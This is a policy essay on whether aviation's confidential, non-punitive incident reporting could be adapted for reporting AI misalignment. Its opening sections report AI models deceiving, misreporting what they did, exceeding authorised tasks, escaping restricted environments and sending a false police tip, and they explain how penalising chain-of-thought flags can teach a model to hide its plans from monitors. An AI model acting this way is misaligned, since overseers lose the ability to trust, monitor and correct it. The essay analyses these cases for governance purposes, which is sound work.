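# Aviation's non-punitive incident reporting as a model for reporting AI misalignment

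## What happens to a developer that finds misalignment in its own model?

Under non-punitive incident reporting, a regulator waives some penalties for people or companies that report their own errors. In return, it learns of errors it might otherwise never hear about. Civil aviation has worked this way for decades. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives some penalties for pilots and airlines that report their own violations, but it can still ground an aircraft, whatever it has promised the person who reported the fault.

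AI companies now have a similar problem. Their models sometimes behave in ways that nobody at the company intended, and the company is often the first to know. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, Zaheed Kara recommended that policymakers try out safe harbours, which legally protect developers that report failures early and candidly. But the obvious safety response to a badly behaved model is to stop working on it, and the company's business depends on that work.

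### Misalignment, findings and halts

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or acts in ways that its developer did not intend, such as deceiving its overseers. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy would not load, so the model, which had not been hacked, used the real form on the State Department's live site instead. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

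A misalignment finding is evidence, from tests, monitoring or an incident, that a particular model is misaligned. OpenAI's own tests produced such a finding about GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

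The tests found two faults. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks its users had authorised without checking with them. Sometimes it turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off, which could arise because a model that has learned to get past obstacles may also bypass restrictions that users set deliberately.

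OpenAI had found the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Those good results did not guarantee that the next version would do as well, and only new tests could show the successor's decline.

A halt is a required stop to training or other specified work on an AI model. A law, a regulator or the developer's own rules and decisions can require it. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was not a halt in this sense. OpenAI cancelled the launch but kept refining the underlying model while it looked for the cause of the decline, Digital Trends reported. It hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base.

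OpenAI did impose a halt that month, for a different reason. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them that involved outside tools. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that OpenAI had not known about, which it fixed before resuming training on 1 October. OpenAI calls the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra a separate matter, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

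A halt trigger is a condition that, once met, requires a halt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one in November 2026. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wants to bar companies from training or deploying a model that has passed a set capability threshold unless its safety and security have improved to match.

### Which halts exist and which are proposals

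The easiest halts of 2026 to document are those that companies imposed on themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is scored on the results, and restarted a large one on 28 August, before the September pause.

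Anthropic's halt is the most recent. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the initial training stage, of its next model until at least January. He stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company adopted an experimental rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable.

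These cases show a pattern, though there are only a handful of them. OpenAI stopped training after incidents in which a model escaped. Anthropic delayed training as a precaution. The one clear finding from pre-release tests led a developer to stop a product launch but not training.

Self-imposed halts are also hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic's delay, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The post also notes that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. This is evidence that the delay is real, but not that the conditions for ending it are strict.

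Several proposals would let governments order halts. Amodei's outline for legislation would let regulators block training past the thresholds described above, and would let official or licensed testers block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It would also extend Anthropic's 14-day wait to 60 to 90 days and make it a legal requirement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text.

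Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for a much broader stop, with a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Lifland thinks it needs many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. Amodei thinks the right choices by developers and governments can make the risks very small.

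Most of these proposals tie the halt to a model's capability, or to no condition at all. A misalignment finding would be a different trigger because it requires somebody to look for misalignment, while a developer can cross a capability threshold without ever searching its model for deception. Amodei comes close to this trigger when he writes that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The person who has to notice the problem usually works for the developer.

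### Three ways to avoid a finding

If a rule did require training to stop when misalignment was found, a developer that wanted to continue could choose not to look for misalignment, find it and not report it, or train the model until the visible sign disappeared.

Not looking is the easiest to excuse, because tests take time and money and no company can run all of them. The number of failures a company knows about depends heavily on how hard it searches. Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times reported. A company that had never begun such a review would have known of fewer incidents, and its record would have looked better. Slow detection can also make a record look better, even if nobody intends it. One of Anthropic's models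 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July; Hoefer recounts that the company detected it only in late September and told the department in early October. A rule that counts only detected incidents would have allowed two months of training before this one counted.

A developer can decide not to report misalignment in its own model, and outsiders have trouble detecting this. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Unlike an incident, a bad result in an internal test leaves no victim who may speak up. The GPT-6.1 Astra finding became public through a *Wall Street Journal* report, for which Jain gave an interview, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. If the company had quietly moved its launch date instead, few outsiders would have had reason to ask why.

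Training the sign away is the subtlest of the three, and a developer can do it in good faith. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a developer can have a second model flag any plans to cheat or deceive. If the developer then lowers the training score whenever something is flagged, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the bad plan or by carrying it out without writing it down. Both earn the same score because the penalty depends only on the written text. The flags disappear either way, so the developer may believe that it has repaired the model.

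The same doubt applies whenever a developer checks a repair with the test that first revealed the fault. OpenAI's work on the GPT-6.1 Astra base is ordinary engineering, and nothing suggests that the company means to hide anything. But if a later version passes the tests that this one failed, the result will be stronger evidence of a repair if that version also passes new tests that the training process never used.

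eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's most aligned model to date, by the company's own evaluations, was also harder to monitor through its chain of thought. This may be only because a more capable model needs to write less down, so it does not show that OpenAI trained any warning signs away. But a developer cannot take a monitor that flags nothing as proof that the model is well behaved. OpenAI seems to share this worry. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), it wants the criteria for moving past its first proposed threshold to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

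Developers do have their own reasons to look for misalignment. A model that misdescribes its work is a poor product, and OpenAI had commercial as well as ethical grounds for keeping GPT-6.1 Astra from its customers. Amodei also argues that responsible practices attract staff and that rivals then copy them, which he calls a "race to the top". But these motives are weaker when customers are unlikely to notice the fault, either because the company uses the model only internally or because the fault shows up only in rare tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. OpenAI gave up fairly little by acting on its finding, since it could still sell GPT-6 Astra and keep working on the new base. The case is therefore decent evidence that a developer will report on itself when that means giving up a launch, but little evidence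 of what the same developer would do if it had to give up the training run.

### Halt, punishment and exposure

A developer that reports misalignment can suffer in three ways. A protective halt may stop work on the model until it is safe to continue. Authorities may punish the developer with fines, suspension of its permission to operate, or prosecution. Other people may also use the information in ways that hurt the developer: they may sue, publicity may be bad, and rivals may gain an advantage.

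A candid report of misalignment can expose a developer to both punishment and bad publicity. It sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. As Hoefer observes, this information is valuable for preventing the next incident, but it could be just as valuable to a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. Even if a regulator waives its own fine, others can still sue. A developer can also face public criticism or scrutiny without a court case. The Philadelphia police criticised Anthropic for the delay over the false tip, and a Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents in the week when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

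The halt sets the developer back against its rivals. WPXI reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about half its lead in that time. OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards.

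These are the companies' own estimates, and a company gains some credit by describing its caution as a sacrifice. It is unclear whether investors saw it that way. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, which makes the rise harder to interpret. Anthropic did warn investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The halts so far have been short, and the companies chose when to end them. If a regulator decided when work could resume, the developer could not plan around the date and could lose a good deal more.

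The FAA waives some sanctions for people who report, though not for gross negligence or wilful violations, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA, removes details that would reveal who filed a report. An unsafe aircraft is still grounded. This arrangement suits a pilot, who fears losing his licence most and doesn't own the aircraft. An airline has less to gain, since the grounded aircraft is its own. An AI developer owns its model, may have built its plans for the next year around it, and would bear the cost of halting it. If that is the developer's largest cost, it is unclear whether relief from fines and some protection from lawsuits and bad publicity would be enough to make it look for misalignment and report what it finds.

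## How does a US pilot earn protection by reporting an error?

A US pilot earns protection by sending a written report of the error within ten days to ASRS, which NASA runs. The FAA may not use that report against the pilot. If the error was unintentional and the pilot's recent record is clean, the FAA also waives any fine or suspension. The FAA reached these terms gradually. Its first attempt, prompted by a crash in 1974, failed. Its second was more successful, but the agency cut it back after three years.

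### From TWA 514 to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport outside Washington in a storm. The crew misunderstood the air traffic controller's clearance, misread the approach chart and descended too early. The aircraft hit a ridge in Virginia about 25 nautical miles from the airport, and all 92 people on board died.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place, at night, and barely missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper that makes the case for confidential reporting, the pilots discovered their error only after landing. They told United's new internal reporting program, and United warned all its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines.

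United may also have told the FAA that the wording of approach clearances confused some of its crews. This account comes from *Safety through confidentiality*, an Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) interview with Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018. Connell said the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". If so, the agency lacked a way to act on warnings as well as a way to collect them.

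*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) records that after the crash the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, recommended that the FAA set up a system for reporting incidents. The FAA started one on 30 April 1975. In its circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the FAA promised not to discipline anyone involved in a violation if one of them reported it within five days. The promise did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless operation, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The FAA also kept the right to take "corrective or remedial action" for safety's sake, which it said did not count as discipline. It had therefore separated fixing hazards from punishing people before NASA had any part in the program.

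But the reports went to FAA headquarters. A pilot who wanted anonymity had to ask for it on the form, and the FAA promised it only as far as the law allowed. AOPA writes that the program had received no reports after six months. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law journal article, puts the later increase under NASA at about tenfold, which implies that the earlier program did receive a few reports, though both accounts describe it as a failure.

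Pilots had reasons to avoid reporting to the FAA. The agency had run a supposedly cooperative study of near midair collisions in the 1960s and early 1970s, and Eisenbraun reports that many who supplied the data believed the agency had manipulated it or left it out. Connell recalled that the Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, told the FAA that the system would not work if the FAA received the reports. The union suggested NASA, which does research and has no power to fine pilots or suspend their certificates. NASA's Ames Research Center in California already had specialists in human error, who had started work on an anonymous reporting scheme modelled on a military one.

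James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, pushed the idea through what Connell called a "significant bureaucratic battle". The main aviation organisations agreed to recommend the program to their members after the FAA made some changes, including removing airlines' names from the database. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early summary of its results.

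The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976) left the waiver almost unchanged: a timely report still protected everyone involved in the incident, with much the same exceptions as before. The biggest difference was that reports went to NASA instead of the FAA. This suggests that a promise of leniency does little to encourage reporting when the agency that receives the reports can also punish the people who file them. But the unions and pilots' associations had opposed the FAA's version and endorsed NASA's, and their endorsement may have mattered as much as the change in who received the reports.

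### What happens to a report

The pilot describes the event on a form, online or on paper. NASA has other versions for controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. The pilot provides a narrative as well as facts. On the 1979 version, NASA invited reporters to explain why they thought the event had happened and how to prevent another. A section called the identity strip holds the pilot's name and contact details, and the date and type of event.

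NASA first screens the report for crimes and accidents, an accident being roughly an event that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage. It sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, all with the reporter's name still attached. NASA tells people on its reporting pages not to send such reports to ASRS. Eisenbraun notes that the screeners do not look for breaches of FAA regulations.

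At least two analysts then read the report and identify the hazard. They are retired controllers and mechanics, or active and retired pilots, and NASA bars them from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time. The strip exists mainly so that an analyst can telephone the reporter if something is unclear. In 1979, about 16 per cent of reports needed a call, and the analysts reached about 70 per cent of those reporters.

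NASA stamps the strip with the time of receipt and sends it back to the pilot without keeping a copy. The pilot then holds the proof of who filed the report, and NASA has no name to give anyone who demands one. The analysts also delete the names of people and companies and any other identifying details from the text, and replace airport names with "ZZZ".

Reynard, then director of ASRS, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that confidentiality prevents analysts from contacting anyone else to confirm or refute a report. Each report in the database is therefore one participant's account of an event. The analysts add their own assessment of what contributed to the event and what allowed the crew to recover before it became an accident.

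When a hazard looks urgent, ASRS alerts the FAA or whoever else can deal with it. Eisenbraun describes an early case from Las Vegas. On a moonless night, a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet and then gave him a heading. The pilot, worried about the mountains, had to ask at least three times before he learned that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. ASRS could not have ordered that change. Connell writes in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS does not monitor or demand corrective action, because any appearance of taking sides could make people less willing to report.

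Expert reviewers select about 7 per cent of reports for the public online database. Because reporting is voluntary and the database includes only some of the reports, its totals cannot measure how often an error happens in the air.

### The ban and the waiver

A pilot who reports an error can get two kinds of protection, a ban on using the report as evidence and a waiver of sanction. They have different conditions, and a pilot can have the first without the second.

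Section 91.25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations forbids the FAA to use an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action under the general operating rules for aircraft, unless the information concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA's current circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), extends the same promise to every enforcement action. The ban applies even if the pilot has no clean record, and it sets no filing deadline. It also covers a pilot who admits to breaking a rule on purpose, as long as the breach was not a crime and caused no accident.

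What the ban does not do is stop the FAA from acting on other evidence. If a controller reports the same event, the FAA can build its case from the controller's account as though the pilot had never written to NASA. The waiver is for this situation. Under the 2021 circular, the FAA will impose neither a civil penalty (a fine) nor a certificate suspension if the case meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
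- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an action under 49 U.S.C. § 44709 that discloses a lack of qualification or competency.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the pilot in violation of aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event.
- The pilot proves that he or she completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

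The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report. To claim the waiver, the pilot must show the strip to the FAA, which means giving up some anonymity, but only after the FAA has opened a case based on another source. Even then, the FAA does not see the report's narrative. Air traffic controllers cannot use this waiver because they have their own reporting program.

Even when the waiver applies, the FAA may still formally find that the pilot committed a violation. Shackelford's *FAA updates aviation safety reporting program*, a law firm's note for pilots, stresses this because a pilot might assume that a "NASA report" makes the whole case disappear. A finding rules out another waiver for any violation in the next five years. A pilot can send NASA a report every month and keep the protection, provided that none of those events leads to a finding.

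A pilot who reports an error can also still lose the certificate if the case shows that they are not competent to fly. Section 44709 allows the FAA to re-examine pilots and to amend, suspend or revoke their certificates. The waiver removes the penalty for a lapse but does not protect an incompetent pilot from this process.

The ban on using reports also has a firmer legal basis than the waiver of punishment. The ban is a regulation, while the waiver is in an advisory circular, which the FAA describes as guidance without the force of law. Reynard ranked the ban higher because he thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without the waiver, but that the promise not to use the reports was essential.

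### Why the FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979

In March 1979, the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish the waiver but keep reporters anonymous. He argued that NASA had shown it could protect its sources, so reporters no longer needed a waiver to keep their own reports from being used against them. In his view, the waiver now only let people escape punishment for violations that somebody else had witnessed.

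Eisenbraun reports that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but had to drop another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of the waiver. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also claimed that the FAA already knew about most of the problems ASRS identified, and that ASRS data was often nearly a year old and impossible to verify.

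Aviation groups and a congressional subcommittee objected. Under the 1976 rules, the waiver applied automatically unless the FAA asked NASA about an incident within 45 days. John Burton, the subcommittee's chairman, found that in about 28 per cent of the halted cases the FAA had missed this deadline, so the waiver applied even though nobody had established that a report existed. In another 40 per cent, he found deficiencies in the FAA's equipment or procedures. ASRS managers also examined FAA queries from 1978 and found that only 175 of about 3,300 matched a report. Of those, 21 involved deliberate acts or other matters that the waiver did not cover, so the FAA could still have pursued them.

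These figures weaken Bond's claim that the waiver had crippled enforcement, although in some cases it did protect people whom the FAA wanted to punish. The waiver had never covered accidents, so his opponents made a weak argument when they pointed out that none of the abuses had involved an accident, an injury or a death. Their better evidence was an earlier FAA program for reporting near misses, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The agency withdrew immunity after about a year, and then received so few reports that it abandoned the program.

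Pilots' distrust of the FAA made the dispute harder to settle. John O'Donnell, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, warned that nobody would give detailed information and then let the FAA "build a case against him". Bond's plan would not have allowed that, since the FAA would still never have seen the reports, but pilots who shared O'Donnell's fear would have stopped reporting anyway.

Bond and the ASRS advisory committee reached a compromise, which took effect on 1 July 1979. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979) kept the waiver but made it much narrower. The FAA strengthened the ban on using reports by writing it into its regulations, originally as section 91.57.

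| | 1976 | 1979 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the waiver | Everyone involved in a reported incident | Only the person who reports | Only the person who reports |
| Time to report | 5 days, or 15 for the full account if a notice reaches NASA within 5 | 10 days from the violation | 10 days from the violation, or from when the person knew or should have known of it |
| Effect of earlier violations | None | Any violation found since the program began in 1975 rules out the waiver | Any violation found in the past 5 years rules it out |
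| What the FAA does once it learns of a report | Drops the case | Can finish the case and record a violation | Can finish the case and record a violation |

The rule on earlier violations was strictest in 1979, when a single finding could permanently disqualify a pilot from the waiver. The FAA later shortened the period to five years, a limit Reynard quotes from the circular that followed, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1985).

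Eisenbraun worried that pilots who had already lost the waiver would stop reporting. He also saw a benefit for FAA inspectors, who no longer had to abandon an investigation when they learned that somebody had written to NASA. Reynard thought that keeping the broad waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting program. As the director of ASRS, he had an interest in defending the settlement, but the danger was real because the administrator had just tried to abolish the waiver outright. The total number of reports kept growing for decades, but that alone does not show whether the pilots Eisenbraun worried about stopped reporting.

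### What counts as "inadvertent and not deliberate"

The Fourth Circuit's *Booher v. U.S. Dept. of Transportation* (1994) shows how the test can apply separately to two parts of a single flight. On the evening of 10 July 1989, Richard Booher, a pilot for a supermarket chain, landed safely on a highway in South Carolina after both engines failed. A state trooper saw a man pouring petrol into the wing tank, and Booher told the trooper he had bought it at a nearby Texaco station. He then took off and flew on to Asheville, and later filed a report with NASA.

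The FAA charged Booher with setting off without enough fuel and with using car petrol in an aircraft whose operating instructions required aviation fuel. An administrative law judge found that he had done both. She waived a 30-day suspension for the fuel shortage because it was not deliberate and he had filed his report, but imposed a 40-day suspension for the petrol because he had used it on purpose. Booher argued on appeal that his report should cover both violations, and the Fourth Circuit rejected this under the "plain terms" of the circular.

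The waiver's conditions require a pilot to file a report on time, but not to admit the violation to the FAA or plead guilty when the case is heard. Booher told the judge that contaminated fuel had stopped his engines and that he had never bought any petrol. She believed neither claim but still waived the suspension for the fuel shortage.

The court did not have to define "inadvertent", because Booher did not dispute that he had used the petrol deliberately. It also did not consider whether the word covers a pilot who knowingly takes a serious risk without meaning to break a rule. The 1976 circular had explicitly excluded recklessness and gross negligence, with examples that included buzzing people at dangerously low height and deliberately flying a substantially overweight aircraft. The 1979 circular replaced those terms with "inadvertent and not deliberate", which Eisenbraun read as still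 excluding gross negligence and wilful recklessness. A just culture has to draw a similar line between honest error and misconduct.

### A pilot strays into controlled airspace

Suppose a private pilot misreads a chart and flies into the controlled airspace around a large airport without clearance. A controller notices and tells the FAA.

If the pilot files no report, the FAA can fine her or suspend her certificate. It will consider whether she acted deliberately, how experienced she is, what danger she should have foreseen and what attitude she has shown since. Because her mistake was honest, the penalty may be lighter, but the FAA does not promise to waive it.

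Now suppose she writes to NASA that weekend and gets her stamped strip back. The FAA investigates in the same way, using the controller's evidence, and may find that she committed a violation. If it does, she shows the strip, and the FAA imposes no fine or suspension as long as she has had no other finding against her in the past five years. The finding stays on her record. If she commits another violation two years later, a second report will not earn her a second waiver, though the FAA still could not use that report against her.

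The result would be different if the facts changed. If the controller had never noticed, the FAA would probably have no case, and NASA would learn about a confusing chart that it would otherwise not have heard of. If she had cut through the airspace on purpose to save time, she would lose the waiver, but the FAA would have to prove its case without anything she told NASA. If the investigation showed that she could not navigate competently, the FAA could re-examine her and take away her certificate. If she had collided with another aircraft, NASA would send her report to the NTSB and the FAA with her name on it.

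## Where does just culture draw the line between error and misconduct?

Just culture leaves honest errors unpunished but allows punishment for gross negligence and wilful violations. The hard cases lie in between, where somebody was careless or took a shortcut that colleagues take every day. Safety researchers have devised tests for these cases. Governments, regulators and airlines draw the line differently in their laws and agreements, and a criminal court does not have to follow an airline's version.

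### Why "no blame" gave way to just culture

The FAA never offered pilots a full amnesty, but in the 1990s the idea of a "no-blame culture" became popular. The psychologist James Reason assessed it in his foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the Global Aviation Information Network, a joint industry and government group. He thought it a clear improvement on earlier punitive cultures. Many unsafe acts are slips and mistakes that even the best people make, and punishing them does little to prevent the next one. But the no-blame approach failed to deal with people who wilfully, and often repeatedly, behaved dangerously, and it gave managers no way to tell a culpable act from a blameless one.

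The guide adds that employees would not find a blanket amnesty credible. *Just and fair culture* (2026), by the French safety institute Icsi, credits David Marx with introducing the term "just culture" as safety specialists looked for an approach that would forgive mistakes but not rule violations. *Keys to Safety Culture* (Werfelman and Paylor, 2007) quotes a safety manager at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, who preferred "just" to "no-blame" because the company reserved the right to act against gross negligence and wilful breaches of its safety rules.

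Reason wrote that organisations that had tried to draw the line judged only about 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. He concluded that staff could report most unsafe acts without fear. The figure is rough, and it offers limited comfort to somebody deciding whether to report, who cannot be sure whether a manager will judge their act culpable. A published test makes the manager's judgement easier to predict.

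### Reason's questions and Marx's categories

Reason set out his test as a decision tree in 1997. An investigator works through it separately for each unsafe act that contributed to an accident or serious incident:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it may be sabotage, which is a matter for the criminal law.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or drugs that impair performance? Reason treats a drug taken for a medical condition as less blameworthy than one taken for pleasure.
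3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, the act may be reckless. If not, the organisation helped to cause the violation.
4. Could a well-motivated colleague with comparable skill and qualifications have made the same error in similar circumstances? This is the substitution test. If the answer is yes, the person is probably blameless. If it is no, the investigator checks for poor training, poor selection or inexperience before considering negligence.
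5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? A history does not prove blame, but it may call for training or counselling.

Reason and Alan Hobbs later added a foresight test. The investigator asks whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a dangerous error more likely, such as clowning around on the job or working while exhausted after a double shift. If so, the person can be blamed for that decision even if the error itself was accidental. The person may still have had a good reason, so the investigator then applies the substitution test.

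Marx concentrated on what the person knew about the risk. In the 2001 version that the guide summarises, he separated human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional violation. A negligent person fails to recognise a risk they should have recognised, while a reckless person knowingly takes a serious and unjustifiable risk. Marx would not punish the negligent employee but would allow punishment of the reckless one.

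A simpler version of his scheme has three categories: human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. At-risk behaviour means choosing to cut a corner without seeing the danger, or while mistakenly believing it is justified. Under UMMS (2020), a chart for hospital managers, the manager consoles a person who made an error, coaches one whose behaviour was at-risk and considers corrective action against one who was reckless. In all three cases, the manager also looks for a failure in the system.

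Sparing negligent people is controversial. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which the guide quotes, defends punishing them, arguing that the threat gives people an extra motive to take care before they act. The legal scholars Paul Robinson and Jane Grall replied that someone unaware of a risk arguably doesn't deserve blame and can't be deterred. The threat seems most likely to work on habits, since a mechanic can decide in advance to follow the checklist every time. It can do little to prevent slips of attention, because they aren't deliberate.

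### The wrong runway at Taipei

Hudson's *Drawing the Line*, a paper attached to a Dutch parliamentary document, illustrates the substitution test with the crash of Singapore Airlines flight SQ006 at Taipei in 2000. The aircraft crashed when its crew tried to take off from runway 05R instead of 05L. The same error turned out to have happened the evening before and on earlier occasions, though it had first looked like one crew's failure.

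Under Reason's test, the investigator would first establish that the crew had not meant to use the wrong runway, had taken no drugs and had not knowingly broken a procedure. The earlier errors would then be strong evidence that other qualified pilots could have made the same mistake, so the investigator would probably call it a blameless error. Marx's categories give the same result, because a crew that believes it is on the right runway has not chosen to take a risk. Hudson writes that nobody had reported the earlier errors to the airport, so Singapore Airlines did not know about the hazard.

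The two tests can also give different results. Suppose a captain notices that a sign does not match the runway he expects, but skips the required check to avoid a delay. If the procedure was clear and workable, Reason's third question points towards recklessness. Marx's test depends on what the captain believed. If he assumed the sign was wrong and saw no danger, his behaviour was at-risk and he needs coaching, but if he realised he might be on the wrong runway, he was reckless. The main evidence of what he believed is his own account, and he has a reason to describe his state of mind favourably.

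The substitution test is weakened by hindsight, because the people who apply it usually know how the event ended. Hudson describes research showing that once people know an outcome, they overrate how likely it was and struggle to imagine any other. He therefore wants the substitute to be a comparable person who does not know what happened and who receives only the information available before the critical moment. The guide instead suggests asking a colleague whether he or she would have behaved differently "in the light of how events unfolded", which is a weaker question because it reveals the outcome.

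A bad habit can also pass the substitution test if enough colleagues share it. Punishing one person will not solve the organisation's problem in that case, but the habit is still unsafe. Hudson divides violations by their causes. Some people do not know the rule, some cannot follow it and still do the job, some face an emergency that nobody planned for, and some break it because they think it helps their employer. He sees a clear case for action only against those who break rules for their own benefit, such as a technician who signs off equipment without checking it to leave early.

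People can recognise that kind of conduct as wrong at the time, even without foreseeing an accident. An organisation can therefore list examples in advance, and Hudson wants the people who do the work to write most of the list. He reports that decision charts like Reason's did not bring the expected benefits, and that the workforce usually saw them as "ten ways to get sacked". He also favours sanctions for managers who let bad practices continue and rewards for staff who report their own errors.

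### How Denmark and the European Union fixed the line in law

Before 2001, Danish pilots' reports could be released to the press or used in a prosecution. In 2000, the chairman of the country's air traffic controllers' association went on prime-time television to describe the obstacles to reporting, and parliament took up the issue. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a new law took effect in August 2001. The law required aviation professionals to report safety occurrences and barred the authorities from disclosing the reports. Prosecutors could not use a report against the person who filed it.

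Reporters gained immunity only if they filed within 72 hours and the event did not involve an accident, deliberate sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. These conditions, listed by the Global Aviation Information Network, include no general exception for gross negligence. A sober pilot who took a foolish risk without causing an accident could apparently report it and keep the immunity. This makes protection easier to predict, since nobody has to decide how careless the pilot was. But protection also depends partly on luck, because the same pilot would lose the immunity if the risk led to an accident.

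The European Union relies more on judgement. Its *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines just culture as one in which front-line staff are not punished for "actions, omissions or decisions" that are "commensurate with their experience and training". The definition does not protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Like the substitution test, it takes experience and training into account, so a new first officer need not perform like a veteran captain.

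Pilots in command, maintenance engineers, controllers, ground handlers and other listed groups must report any event that may pose a significant risk to safety within 72 hours of learning of it. Their employer then has 72 hours after learning of the event to tell the authorities. Each organisation must also run a voluntary reporting system for other hazards, and must appoint people to handle all reports independently and protect the identities of those involved.

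Under the regulation's preamble, an employer should not penalise staff on the basis of a report, whether they wrote it or appear in it. If the authorities learn of an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach of the law only through a report, they should not bring disciplinary, administrative or legal proceedings over it. Staff who appear in somebody else's report lose their protection if they had a duty to report the same event and intentionally did not.

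*European Union Regulations* quotes the two exceptions in Article 16(10). The first is wilful misconduct. The second requires both a "manifest, severe and serious disregard" of an obvious risk and a profound failure to take the care that was evidently required. That failure must also cause foreseeable damage or seriously compromise safety. An ordinary careless mistake falls well short of this. Unlike Marx's definition of recklessness, the wording does not clearly require the person to have recognised the risk, so a tribunal could find that a risk was obvious even though the pilot had missed it.

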